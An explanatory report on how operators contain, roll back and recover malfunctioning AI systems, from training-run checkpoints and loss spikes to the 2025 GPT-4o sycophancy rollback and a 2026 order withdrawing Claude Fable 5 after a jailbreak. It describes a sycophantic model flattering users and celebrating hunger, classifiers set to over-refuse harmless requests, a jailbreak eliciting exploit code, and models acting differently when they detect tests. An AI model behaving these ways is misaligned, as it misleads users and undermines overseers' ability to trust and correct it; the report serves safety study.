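# Safe intervention in and recovery of malfunctioning advanced AI systems

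## The parts of an AI system that can fail and be restored

Operators intervene in a malfunctioning AI system when they examine, limit, change or stop it. Recovery means returning the system, and anything it has damaged, to a state that people can rely on. Software engineers have done both for decades, saving copies of a working system and going back to them after a failure. This is harder with AI systems because much of their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and because some of them now act on files, accounts and payments that no saved copy of the system contains.

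### From training to a running agent

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, programs that pass data through many layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, and the weights together determine how the model responds to an input. As the model processes an input, it also computes intermediate values, called activations, which change with every input. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

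The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make such a model. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and reinforcement learning (RL), which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications, and then build it into a product. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers keep updating both the model and the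 system after release, so a product can change while its name stays the same.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on files, services and networks. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop. A program around the model, called the harness, sends the model a context containing the instructions, the actions so far and their results. The model produces text, and the harness interprets part of it as a request to use a tool, such as a command on the local machine or an update to a remote database. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model therefore cannot delete files unless a harness with permission to delete them acts on its output. Operators can intervene at that point without changing the model's weights.

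### What counts as a malfunction

For recovery purposes, a malfunction is any behaviour that departs from what the system's developers and operators intend, whatever the cause. One cause is numerical breakdown, in which the arithmetic goes wrong during training or use. A model can also compute correctly but have learned unintended behaviour. This can happen when developers reward an imperfect proxy for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at producing correct answers. It can also happen when the model learns the wrong pattern from its training examples. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.

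In a faulty configuration, the model's weights are sound but are run with a wrong setting, a badly worded instruction or a misconfigured server. A harmful action is a malfunction that has already had real effects, such as deleted data or money sent to the wrong account. Any of the other faults can lead to a harmful action.

Many malfunctions in an AI system arise outside the model. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) sorts fifteen kinds of failure into three groups, and only the reasoning errors arise inside the model. The rest come from the input and context, or from the tools and software around the model. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists stale memory and infrastructure changes among the causes. Deliberate misuse is usually a separate category, but the distinction is less clear with agents. If an agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, the operator faces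 the same repairs as after an accident.

### Five layers of state

A system's state is everything about it that can change and affects what it does next. For recovery, it helps to divide this state into five layers, because they differ in how well they can be copied.

| Layer | Exact copy? | What the copy leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | The software, hardware and instructions with which the model runs |
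| Extra state of a training run | Yes, if the developer saves it along with the weights | Causes outside the run, such as a failing machine |
| Settings and system prompt | Yes | How a particular model responds to them |
| Conversation and stored memory | Yes, as text | Cached activations on the server, and the effects of past actions |
| External state | Local files often, remote services rarely | Whatever other people and systems have done since |

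A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. Engineers use the word for a file of weights, a whole training run or an agent's session, and restoring one of these does not restore the others.

Weights are the easiest part to restore because they are stored as large files that can be copied exactly without changing the original. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can make old models available again. It described this as a small and low-cost step. Keeping old models in service is more expensive, with costs rising roughly in line with the number of models offered.

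An AI system can malfunction even when its weights are intact. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the output of Anthropic's Claude models. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating how probable each candidate is and picking among the likeliest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains that on one type of chip, some of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and some at 32-bit. The two could give different results for which token was most probable, and the best candidate was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they deployed a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug in a fast, approximate sorting routine. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on.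 The engineers rolled back the code and did not need to change the weights. Running the same weights on an ordinary processor would not have revealed the problem, because the sorting routine gave correct results there.

A training run in progress has state besides the model's weights, such as the training algorithm's running averages and the run's position in the training data. A checkpoint that saves only the weights is enough to use the model but not to resume the run exactly where it stopped.

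Settings include the tools an agent may use, the filters on its output and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Settings are text and numbers, so they can be copied exactly. But restoring a rule does not make the system obey it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of the rule files that developers give to agents, which found that 84 to 96 per cent of the security rules in them had no control in the harness to enforce them.

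Conversation and memory are harder to restore than they seem. An agent has a working context (what the model currently receives), a transcript of the session and often a persistent memory that carries over to later sessions. The working context is lost when its window resets or the process stops, unless the harness has saved it elsewhere (*Externalization in LLM Agents*, 2026). When a long session outgrows the window, the harness condenses the older part. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the condensed version kept on average only 17 per cent of the constraints that users had stated. Restoring a checkpoint made after that point does not bring back the lost constraints.

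A restore can also leave behind data that should have been removed. Servers cache activations from earlier text to avoid recomputing them. In tests on seven families of openly available models, a harness discarded part of a conversation but the server kept the cache. The leftover values changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded words were no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. Shah and Kathrotia expect the problem mainly in services that hold a session open over many turns, so it is probably not universal.

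External state is everything outside the model that its actions have changed. How much of it an operator can copy depends on where it is. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training coding agents, runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine and saves the entire file system and the matching conversation after every turn. This works because the harness forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running during the save. Other tools cover less. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores deleted files and removes new ones, but only on the paths it tracks. According to Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, its checkpoints record only changes made through the agent's own editing tools, so rewinding does not undo changes the agent makes to files with shell commands.

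Saved copies mostly cover only the local machine. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that restoring a checkpoint recovers local state but cannot undo what an agent has already done to external services. Guo and colleagues give the example of an agent that corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of its changes. Rolling back the local machine removes the report but leaves the changes in the database. Their system stores the information it needs for compensating actions, such as refunds, which offset an earlier action when nobody can restore the old state directly. Even after a complete restore, the harness must either keep or discard the conversation history. Keeping it gives the model an account of effects that no longer exist, but discarding it may lead the agent to repeat the mistake. Guo and colleagues therefore attach a record of failed attempts to each saved state. In *Revisable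 by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) similarly distinguish an agent's context, which can always be returned to an earlier point, from the outside world, which can be only partly restored.

### One symptom, five possible sources

Suppose an assistant that tidies a company's documents begins to delete files it should keep. The fault may be in the weights, because RL rewarded a short file list and deleting files is the quickest way to get one. If the developer is still training the model, the training run may still use the faulty reward, and a model restored to last week's weights will learn to delete files again by next week. The fault may instead be in the system prompt, where perhaps somebody added "keep the workspace clean". It may be in the harness, which perhaps dropped the user's request to spare the archive when it condensed the conversation. Or it may be in the file system, where perhaps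 a colleague redirected the folder named "temporary" to the live archive, so that a command that would have been right the day before now deletes archived files.

Suppose an AI assistant is wrongly deleting documents, and the operator replaces its model with last month's version. If the weights were at fault, the deletions stop. If a false note in persistent memory was at fault, the older model receives the same note and keeps deleting documents, and the operator may wrongly conclude that both versions are bad. Restoring the documents from a backup doesn't fix the cause in either case, so the assistant deletes them again.

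A milder version of this happened in the spring of 2026, when users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that the model had got worse. In Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes, none of them to the weights:

- On March 4 it lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten delays. It reversed this on April 7.
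- On March 26 it released a change that should have cleared old reasoning once from sessions idle for more than an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Engineers fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16 it added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of responses. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in one evaluation, and the company removed the line on April 20.

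The first two changes affected both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so switching between them did not remove the fault. The third was released with a new model, Opus 4.7, so people could easily have blamed the new weights. Each change affected a different share of users at a different time, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and two unrelated experiments made the March 26 bug harder to reproduce.

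### The possible responses

Containment means limiting what a misbehaving system can reach or affect before anyone understands the fault. In the example, the operator withdraws the assistant's permission to delete. For models that a developer serves over the internet, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists further options that keep the model running but reduce the harm it can do: blocking certain users, capping the number of outputs per hour, filtering the outputs or prohibiting high-stakes uses.

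Read-only inspection means examining a model's weights, activations or outputs without changing them. Running an AI assistant on a dummy folder also counts as read-only, provided its tools cannot reach live files or systems.

Invasive intervention changes the weights or the activations to study or repair a fault. A change to the activations lasts only while the operator keeps applying it, but a change to the weights persists in every later use of that copy and can damage abilities that nobody meant to change.

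Rollback replaces the current state or version with an earlier saved one. Because this also restores any faults in the earlier version, that version should be known-good, meaning that tests and use give reason to trust it. Age alone is weak evidence that a version is sound, because a fault can go unnoticed for months until an unrelated change triggers it, as happened with the sorting bug of 2025.

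Retraining trains the model further on corrected examples or with a corrected reward. It is also invasive because it alters the weights, but the developer chooses the examples or reward, and the training algorithm determines which weights to change.

O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" for anything from taking a model off the market to destroying it. An operator can restart the model afterwards only if a copy of its weights survives. Stopping an agent partway through a task also leaves its changes to external systems incomplete.

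### How this differs from surgery

A developer can copy a model's weights, examine the copy away from users, and try a repair on it. If the repair fails, the developer can discard the copy, and the original is unaffected. Invasive repairs are somewhat like surgery, but a surgeon has no copy of the patient to test them on. External state is much more like the patient, because there is usually only one live customer database, and a developer can't make someone unread an email.

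Testing a copy of the model can reveal only faults that lie in the weights or that the test setting reproduces, and the test setting may itself change the model's behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests and may produce different outputs in a test than in real use. Good behaviour in a tested copy is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary program.

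Copying also hinders the developer once the weights are public, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the faulty version, whatever the developer does with its own copy. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals to models whose developers still control access, and consider the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open models.

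## Rewinding a training run: the loss spikes of PaLM

A training run is fairly easy to restore, because almost everything that changes during it is on the developer's own machines. A developer who returns to an earlier checkpoint loses computing time, but has no payments to refund or customer records to repair. The classic case is PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights that Google presented in 2022.

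The problem in PaLM's training was visible in its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many positions. At a single position, the loss is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, and 6.9 if it gave one in a thousand.

Training lowers the loss in steps. In each step, the training algorithm takes a batch of examples, computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly (the gradient), and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then slowly. A loss spike is a sharp jump in the loss. Some spikes fade within a few steps, but others ruin the model unless somebody intervenes.

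### Google's remedy and the replay test

*COPUS* (2026) reports roughly 20 loss spikes in PaLM's training. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023) reports dozens and describes how Google's engineers handled them. The engineers restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before the spike and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, so the restarted model did not train on the data from just before and during the spike, and the spike did not recur. For a spike at step 50,000, they might load the checkpoint from step 49,900 and continue with batch 50,200.

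To test whether bad data in the skipped batches had caused the spikes, Google's engineers fed the same batches to the model again from a different checkpoint. The loss did not spike, so the batches were not enough to cause a spike by themselves. Molybog and colleagues conclude that the cause was the combination of a particular batch and a particular state of the training run.

That result doesn't rule out the data as a cause, since a spike may require both a particular batch and a particular model state. The success of the remedy doesn't show whether the data or the state mattered either, because the engineers changed both at the same time.

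A later run comes closer to separating them. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes training a model with about 375 billion weights. Near step 199,555, its loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, apparently on the same data, and spiked again. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without trouble. But new spikes followed a few hundred steps later, and the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it through. Most likely, the latest checkpoint already contained the unstable state, so resuming from it brought the instability back.

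Molybog and colleagues trace that instability to Adam, the algorithm that nearly all large training runs use. For every weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, *m*, and a running average of their squares, *v*. It moves the weight by

learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

where the learning rate sets the overall size of the step and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √*v* keeps the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients. But *v* adapts slowly, so if gradients suddenly grow, Adam divides by a figure that is too small and the weights move too far. Molybog and colleagues argue that Adam's combined update can become large while having almost nothing to do with the direction that lowers the loss. They reproduced the spikes at Meta in a model with 546 billion weights, using different hardware, code and data. Most faded within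 about a dozen steps without any skipping, and models with 7 and 30 billion weights had none. They add that blaming Adam with confidence would take a comparable run with another algorithm.

Some data is still more likely than other data to cause loss spikes. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports long repeated sequences in many of the batches where an open model's training spiked. A sequence that caused a spike might not do so after the data was reshuffled. Filtering out documents with such sequences made spikes rarer but did not end them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the very start of training to text with abnormally little variety, such as one token repeated across the whole context.

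The loss during a spike can depend heavily on a single input token. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provoked spikes in small models by setting the learning rate unusually high. During one spike, the loss reached 610 on the token "ery", which the model had to predict after "Command" to make "Commandery". When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7. Skipping the batches that set off spikes and restoring an earlier optimiser state got the run past one spike, but the model remained just as prone to them and more soon followed. Chen and colleagues caution that spikes provoked this way may differ from those in large, ordinary runs.

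### What an exact restart needs

To continue a run as if nothing had happened, a developer has to restore five things:

- the weights;
- the optimiser state, which for Adam means *m* and *v* for every weight, plus a count of the steps taken;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule, since developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run and often lower it later;
- the position in the training data, so that the run neither repeats batches nor misses any;
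- the random seeds and the current state of the random-number generators, which control shuffling and any other random choices.

The optimiser state makes a full training checkpoint much larger than the model itself. The published weights of the largest *K2-Horizon* model take up 758 gigabytes. Its developers used twice as many bytes for each weight during training, and if they stored *m* and *v* the same way, a full checkpoint took up about 4.5 terabytes.

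Almost halfway through pre-training, the K2 Team deliberately restarted this model from its weights alone and raised the learning rate again from almost zero over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 just before the restart and 1.10 over the first hundred steps after it. The team changed the mix of training data at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from discarding the optimiser state.

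Accidental omissions are worse because developers may not notice them. *Plumbline* (2026), which deals with checking training software, lists five problems in which a resumed run differed from its checkpoint, affecting items including the learning-rate schedule, the data position, the optimiser's step count and part of a table of weights. None raised an error, and the runs kept training. A developer can look for such problems by saving a checkpoint, training for another hundred steps, then restoring the checkpoint, repeating those steps and comparing the losses.

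Even a perfect restore may not give identical numbers, because computers round, and the rounded sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A large run adds up gradients from thousands of chips, and the order can depend on how the software divides the work and which partial sum arrives first. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit can grow.

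Software can make operations run in the same order every time, which usually slows training, and a replay on healthy hardware then matches exactly. The K2 Team's replays evidently did not match, since one attempt got past the point where five others spiked. When replays vary, a test like Google's needs several of them to show that changing the state or data prevented the spike, because a single replay without a spike could be luck.

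### How often to save

If a developer saves too rarely, each failure destroys hours of work, but saving too often also wastes time. Young's approximation, a standard rule in computing, balances the two. Let *C* be the time one save takes, *M* the mean time between failures and *T* the interval between saves. Saving takes up a fraction *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes on average halfway between two saves and destroys *T*/2 of work, and it does so once in every *M*, so the fraction lost to failures is *T*/(2*M*). The total is smallest when the two fractions are equal, which gives

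*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) contains the figures needed to apply this. Meta trained its largest model on about 16,000 chips that worked in lockstep, so one failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Over 54 days Meta counted 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, which is an average of one unexpected interruption about every 186 minutes. If a save takes one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes.

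At that interval, saving and lost work each take about 5 per cent of the time, before counting restart time. Meta reported that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went into useful training, so its saves probably held up the run for less than the assumed minute. It also reported working to shorten both saving and start-up. Faster saves delay the run less and make it worthwhile to save more often, which reduces lost work. With a five-second save, the same formula gives an interval of under six minutes and a total loss of about 3 per cent.

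Because the rule takes a square root, the interval is not very sensitive to errors in the estimated failure rate. *TrainMover* (2024) gives 2.7 hours between failures for the same Llama 3 job, which shortens the interval only to 18 minutes. For a job on 1,024 chips, it gives 7.9 hours, which makes the interval 31 minutes.

Developers have made saving checkpoints faster by dividing the work among chips. In the K2 Team's run, each chip wrote its own part of the checkpoint in parallel, about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to a separate storage service. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes an earlier case, in which a developer lost a good deal of progress to restarts in one large run. For its next large run, which trained a model with 123 billion weights, the developer saved more often, added a way to save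 before a deliberate stop, and lost less progress.

### Faults that get into the backups

Young's approximation assumes that engineers notice a failure at once and that the last checkpoint is sound. Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware computes a wrong value without reporting an error, can violate both assumptions. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the usual cause is a hidden defect that affects results only under certain conditions or after enough wear. The researchers took machines flagged as unhealthy in a production fleet and ran the same training on them and on healthy machines. Their software fixed the order of operations, so they could attribute any difference in the results to the hardware.

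Meta attributed six of its 419 unexpected interruptions to silent corruption, though that figure includes only the cases it detected. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) reports controlled experiments on the effects of such corruption in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some corruption behaved like harmless noise, some produced short spikes or undefined values that spread through the calculation, and some left the weights permanently off course.

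Corruption gets into checkpoints through ordinary training. A faulty chip returns a wrong gradient, Adam uses it to update the weights and its own running averages, and the next checkpoint saves both. Checking the file for damage won't reveal the problem, because the wrong values were saved correctly. If nobody notices the fault for a day, a run that saves every 19 minutes will have produced about 75 suspect checkpoints. Restoring the newest one brings the corruption back, and the chip can cause it again if it is still in use.

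Engineers therefore need some checkpoints that are much older than the latest. The K2 Team deletes most of its old checkpoints to save space but keeps one about every 5,000 steps. It keeps these for evaluation, but it could also restart training from them if the recent ones turned out to be bad.

Catching corruption early limits how far back a developer has to go. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes ByteRobust, a system at the Chinese company ByteDance that recorded 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months on 9,600 chips. It detects hidden faults from fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradient, so a fault has already affected training by the time the system raises an alarm. Altenbernd and Wiesner instead look for suspicious updates and recompute the latest step when they find one, which avoids a rollback. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, recompute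 only the part of the model where they found that errors do lasting damage, and check the rest with less computation. This added between 1.65 and 6.76 per cent to the running time. They tested it on two small models with artificial faults, so its value in a run the size of Llama 3's is still uncertain.

### Automatic rollback and prevention

Many training teams no longer rewind after every spike. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can reduce test scores to the level of random guessing. The training method it describes skips the update when a spike is detected, moves the data to a later batch, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. For *K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team rolled back only after wide spikes.

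It is less clear whether narrow spikes are harmless. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model for biological data, compares checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on text and sequences kept out of training, and finds no meaningful difference. *SPAM* (2025) reports harmful effects from such spikes and proposes a version of Adam that scales down spiking gradients and resets its running averages at regular intervals. The BioMatrix comparison is more practical because it tests whether a recovered model is worse than it was before the spike, but it covers only two runs, of models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights.

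The decision to roll back is now partly automatic. The monitor for the largest K2-Horizon model checks the recent loss every 30 minutes. If it finds ten consecutive steps with a loss above 0.97, including at least one above 1.2, it restarts the run from the last checkpoint before the first of those steps. The team deliberately set no limit on how often the monitor may return to the same checkpoint, so that repeated failures would draw an engineer's attention to a bad one. As a result, the run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times. Over all of pre-training, the run went back beyond its latest checkpoint 40 times. The largest of these rollbacks discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

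A monitor of this kind tracks only the loss, so it cannot find a checkpoint from before a model learned some unwanted behaviour. It can also react to noise. In *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (2026), a controller instead tests the model on a fixed set of examples, then accepts the update or rolls it back. In small experiments with deliberately damaged updates, the controller intervened rarely and near the moment of failure, while rollback based on the training loss came late and often raised false alarms. A run can also resume from an average of several checkpoints saved before the spike. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025), this got a small unstable model past its spike.

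Prevention has probably reduced the need for rollback more than any of these. Meta saw few loss spikes while training Llama 3 and never had to intervene because of one. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one spike in the entire run, after the model's developers used detailed monitoring to find and fix the causes of instability.

It is also the better answer to a slower failure that Chen and colleagues call a time-bomb spike, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. A model turns its scores for the candidate tokens into probabilities, and those scores can all drift upwards together. In exact arithmetic this is harmless, because only the differences between scores affect the probabilities. But in the 16-bit format that developers commonly use, scores of 300.2 and 300.9 both round to 300, although the second token should be about twice as likely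 as the first. In the experiments, runs at the lowest precision failed first, and runs that computed the last layer at 32 bits stayed stable.

Going back a few hundred steps would probably not help there, because the drift builds up over much of the run and recent checkpoints already contain it. Computing the last layer at 32 bits works but is slow and takes more memory. Chen and colleagues found three less demanding methods that also prevented the failure in their small models: penalising large scores, a method Google had introduced with PaLM; re-centring the last layer's weights after every step; and training that layer with a simpler algorithm than Adam.

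## Withdrawing a released model: GPT-4o in 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Unlike rewinding a training run, withdrawing a released model affects people outside the company who are already using it, and the developer can't take back the answers they have received. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced a faulty version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, about five days after it began releasing the update. In June 2026 Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for eighteen days because of a US government order. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the model had a serious fault.

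### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI had introduced it there in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness within a year. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI makes these updates. The company fine-tunes a pre-trained model on good answers written by people or other models, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which rate the model's answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and users' approval. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has.

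The April 2025 update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for instance by exploiting the quirks of the people who rate the answers. The updated GPT-4o flattered users and also fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

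Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user announces a plan to quit a job tomorrow, and the model can either answer frankly or praise the plan. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the praise 0.6, so training favours frankness. Users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If these ratings count for 30 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the praise 0.69, so training favours praise even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

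In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. On May 2 it wrote more cautiously that each of the combined changes may have played a part. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI did not report retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would have separated the changes' effects.

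### The tests that passed

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of tasks in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. The results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn good ratings. The A/B test was therefore weak evidence about this fault, since a model that has learned to please its raters will do well when judged by their ratings.

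The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model reported that the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, when the measurements were positive. It launched the update, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

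### A new prompt, then the old model

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and users' feedback for two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours.

Engineers can change a system prompt quickly, but the model still has the tendencies it learned in training. The rollback instead removed the retrained weights from service. Because it reversed all of the combined changes, OpenAI didn't need to know which of them had caused the trouble, but the rollback also removed any real improvements in the update.

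OpenAI says only that the rollback took 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It probably took that long because many servers have to load different weights while others keep answering, and because a gradual switch lets engineers spot errors while they affect only part of the traffic. The Sunday prompt may have complicated the rollback further, since instructions that restrain one version can make another too cold. Going back to an old version is still a change to a live system and can expose new problems. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers uncovered a second bug when they removed a workaround.

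Rolling back a model's weights does not change its past conversations. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew." Somebody with a real eating disorder could have received the same reply, and OpenAI had seen many more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier. OpenAI described no attempt to find or contact people whom the faulty version had advised badly.

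Old conversations can also affect the restored model. When a user continues a chat from the previous week, the model's context includes its earlier replies, along with any flattery in them, and it may continue in the same way. OpenAI did not report clearing conversations or stored memories from the days of the faulty update.

The older version also had faults. OpenAI described its answers as "more balanced", but had approved it, like the newer one, without a deployment test for sycophancy. It was considered known-good because it had been used before and the newer version was worse. OpenAI evidently did not consider the problem solved, because after the rollback it was still testing new fixes and revising how it used feedback.

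OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests for later launches and to let behavioural problems block a release, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, so users who found ChatGPT suddenly effusive had little indication that the model had changed.

### The order against Fable 5

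On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

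Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found one within days. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter with White House officials on June 11, during a call about something else. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain permission before letting any foreign national use either model. He relied on export-control law, whose reach over online AI services is disputed. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees.

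According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. They were offline by 10 p.m. Its other models stayed in service.

The government said Anthropic had refused to act on a real danger. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, citing Politico, reports that senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade the company to take Fable down voluntarily. One official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us." *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that another official accused the company of "recklessness"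 in its response to the vulnerabilities. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, similarly complained that Anthropic had prioritized keeping its consumer model available over safety, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*.

A source familiar with Anthropic described much less warning, telling Herrera and Nolan that the government gave the company 90 minutes and had never before indicated that it considered Fable a threat to national security. In their timeline, officials first contacted Anthropic on the Friday and the order arrived that afternoon, which is hard to reconcile with 24 hours of persuasion beforehand. Four Members of Congress (2026) wrote to Lutnick on June 18 to ask when his department had first raised its concerns, and whether it had given Anthropic the evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

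The two sides also disagreed about the jailbreak itself. Anthropic described it as little more than asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, which led the model to a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. But Anthropic reported that every other model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. It classed the request as borderline, the kind Fable's classifiers were supposed to block only because Anthropic had deliberately set them to reject many harmless requests as well.

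If those tests are right, taking Fable offline denied attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere. But the company ran the tests itself, and they cover only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Somebody using a variation on the method might obtain more. Based on the evidence both sides made public, a safeguard failed to block something it should have blocked. That counts as a malfunction, but nobody has publicly shown that it was dangerous.

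The government may also have had other reasons. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that officials had never mentioned this to the company, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release. Trust had suffered after Anthropic gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos. A better classifier would not have resolved such concerns.

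### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. The members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift the order and who would decide. Without those answers, a developer in Anthropic's position has to guess which repair will be enough to get the order lifted.

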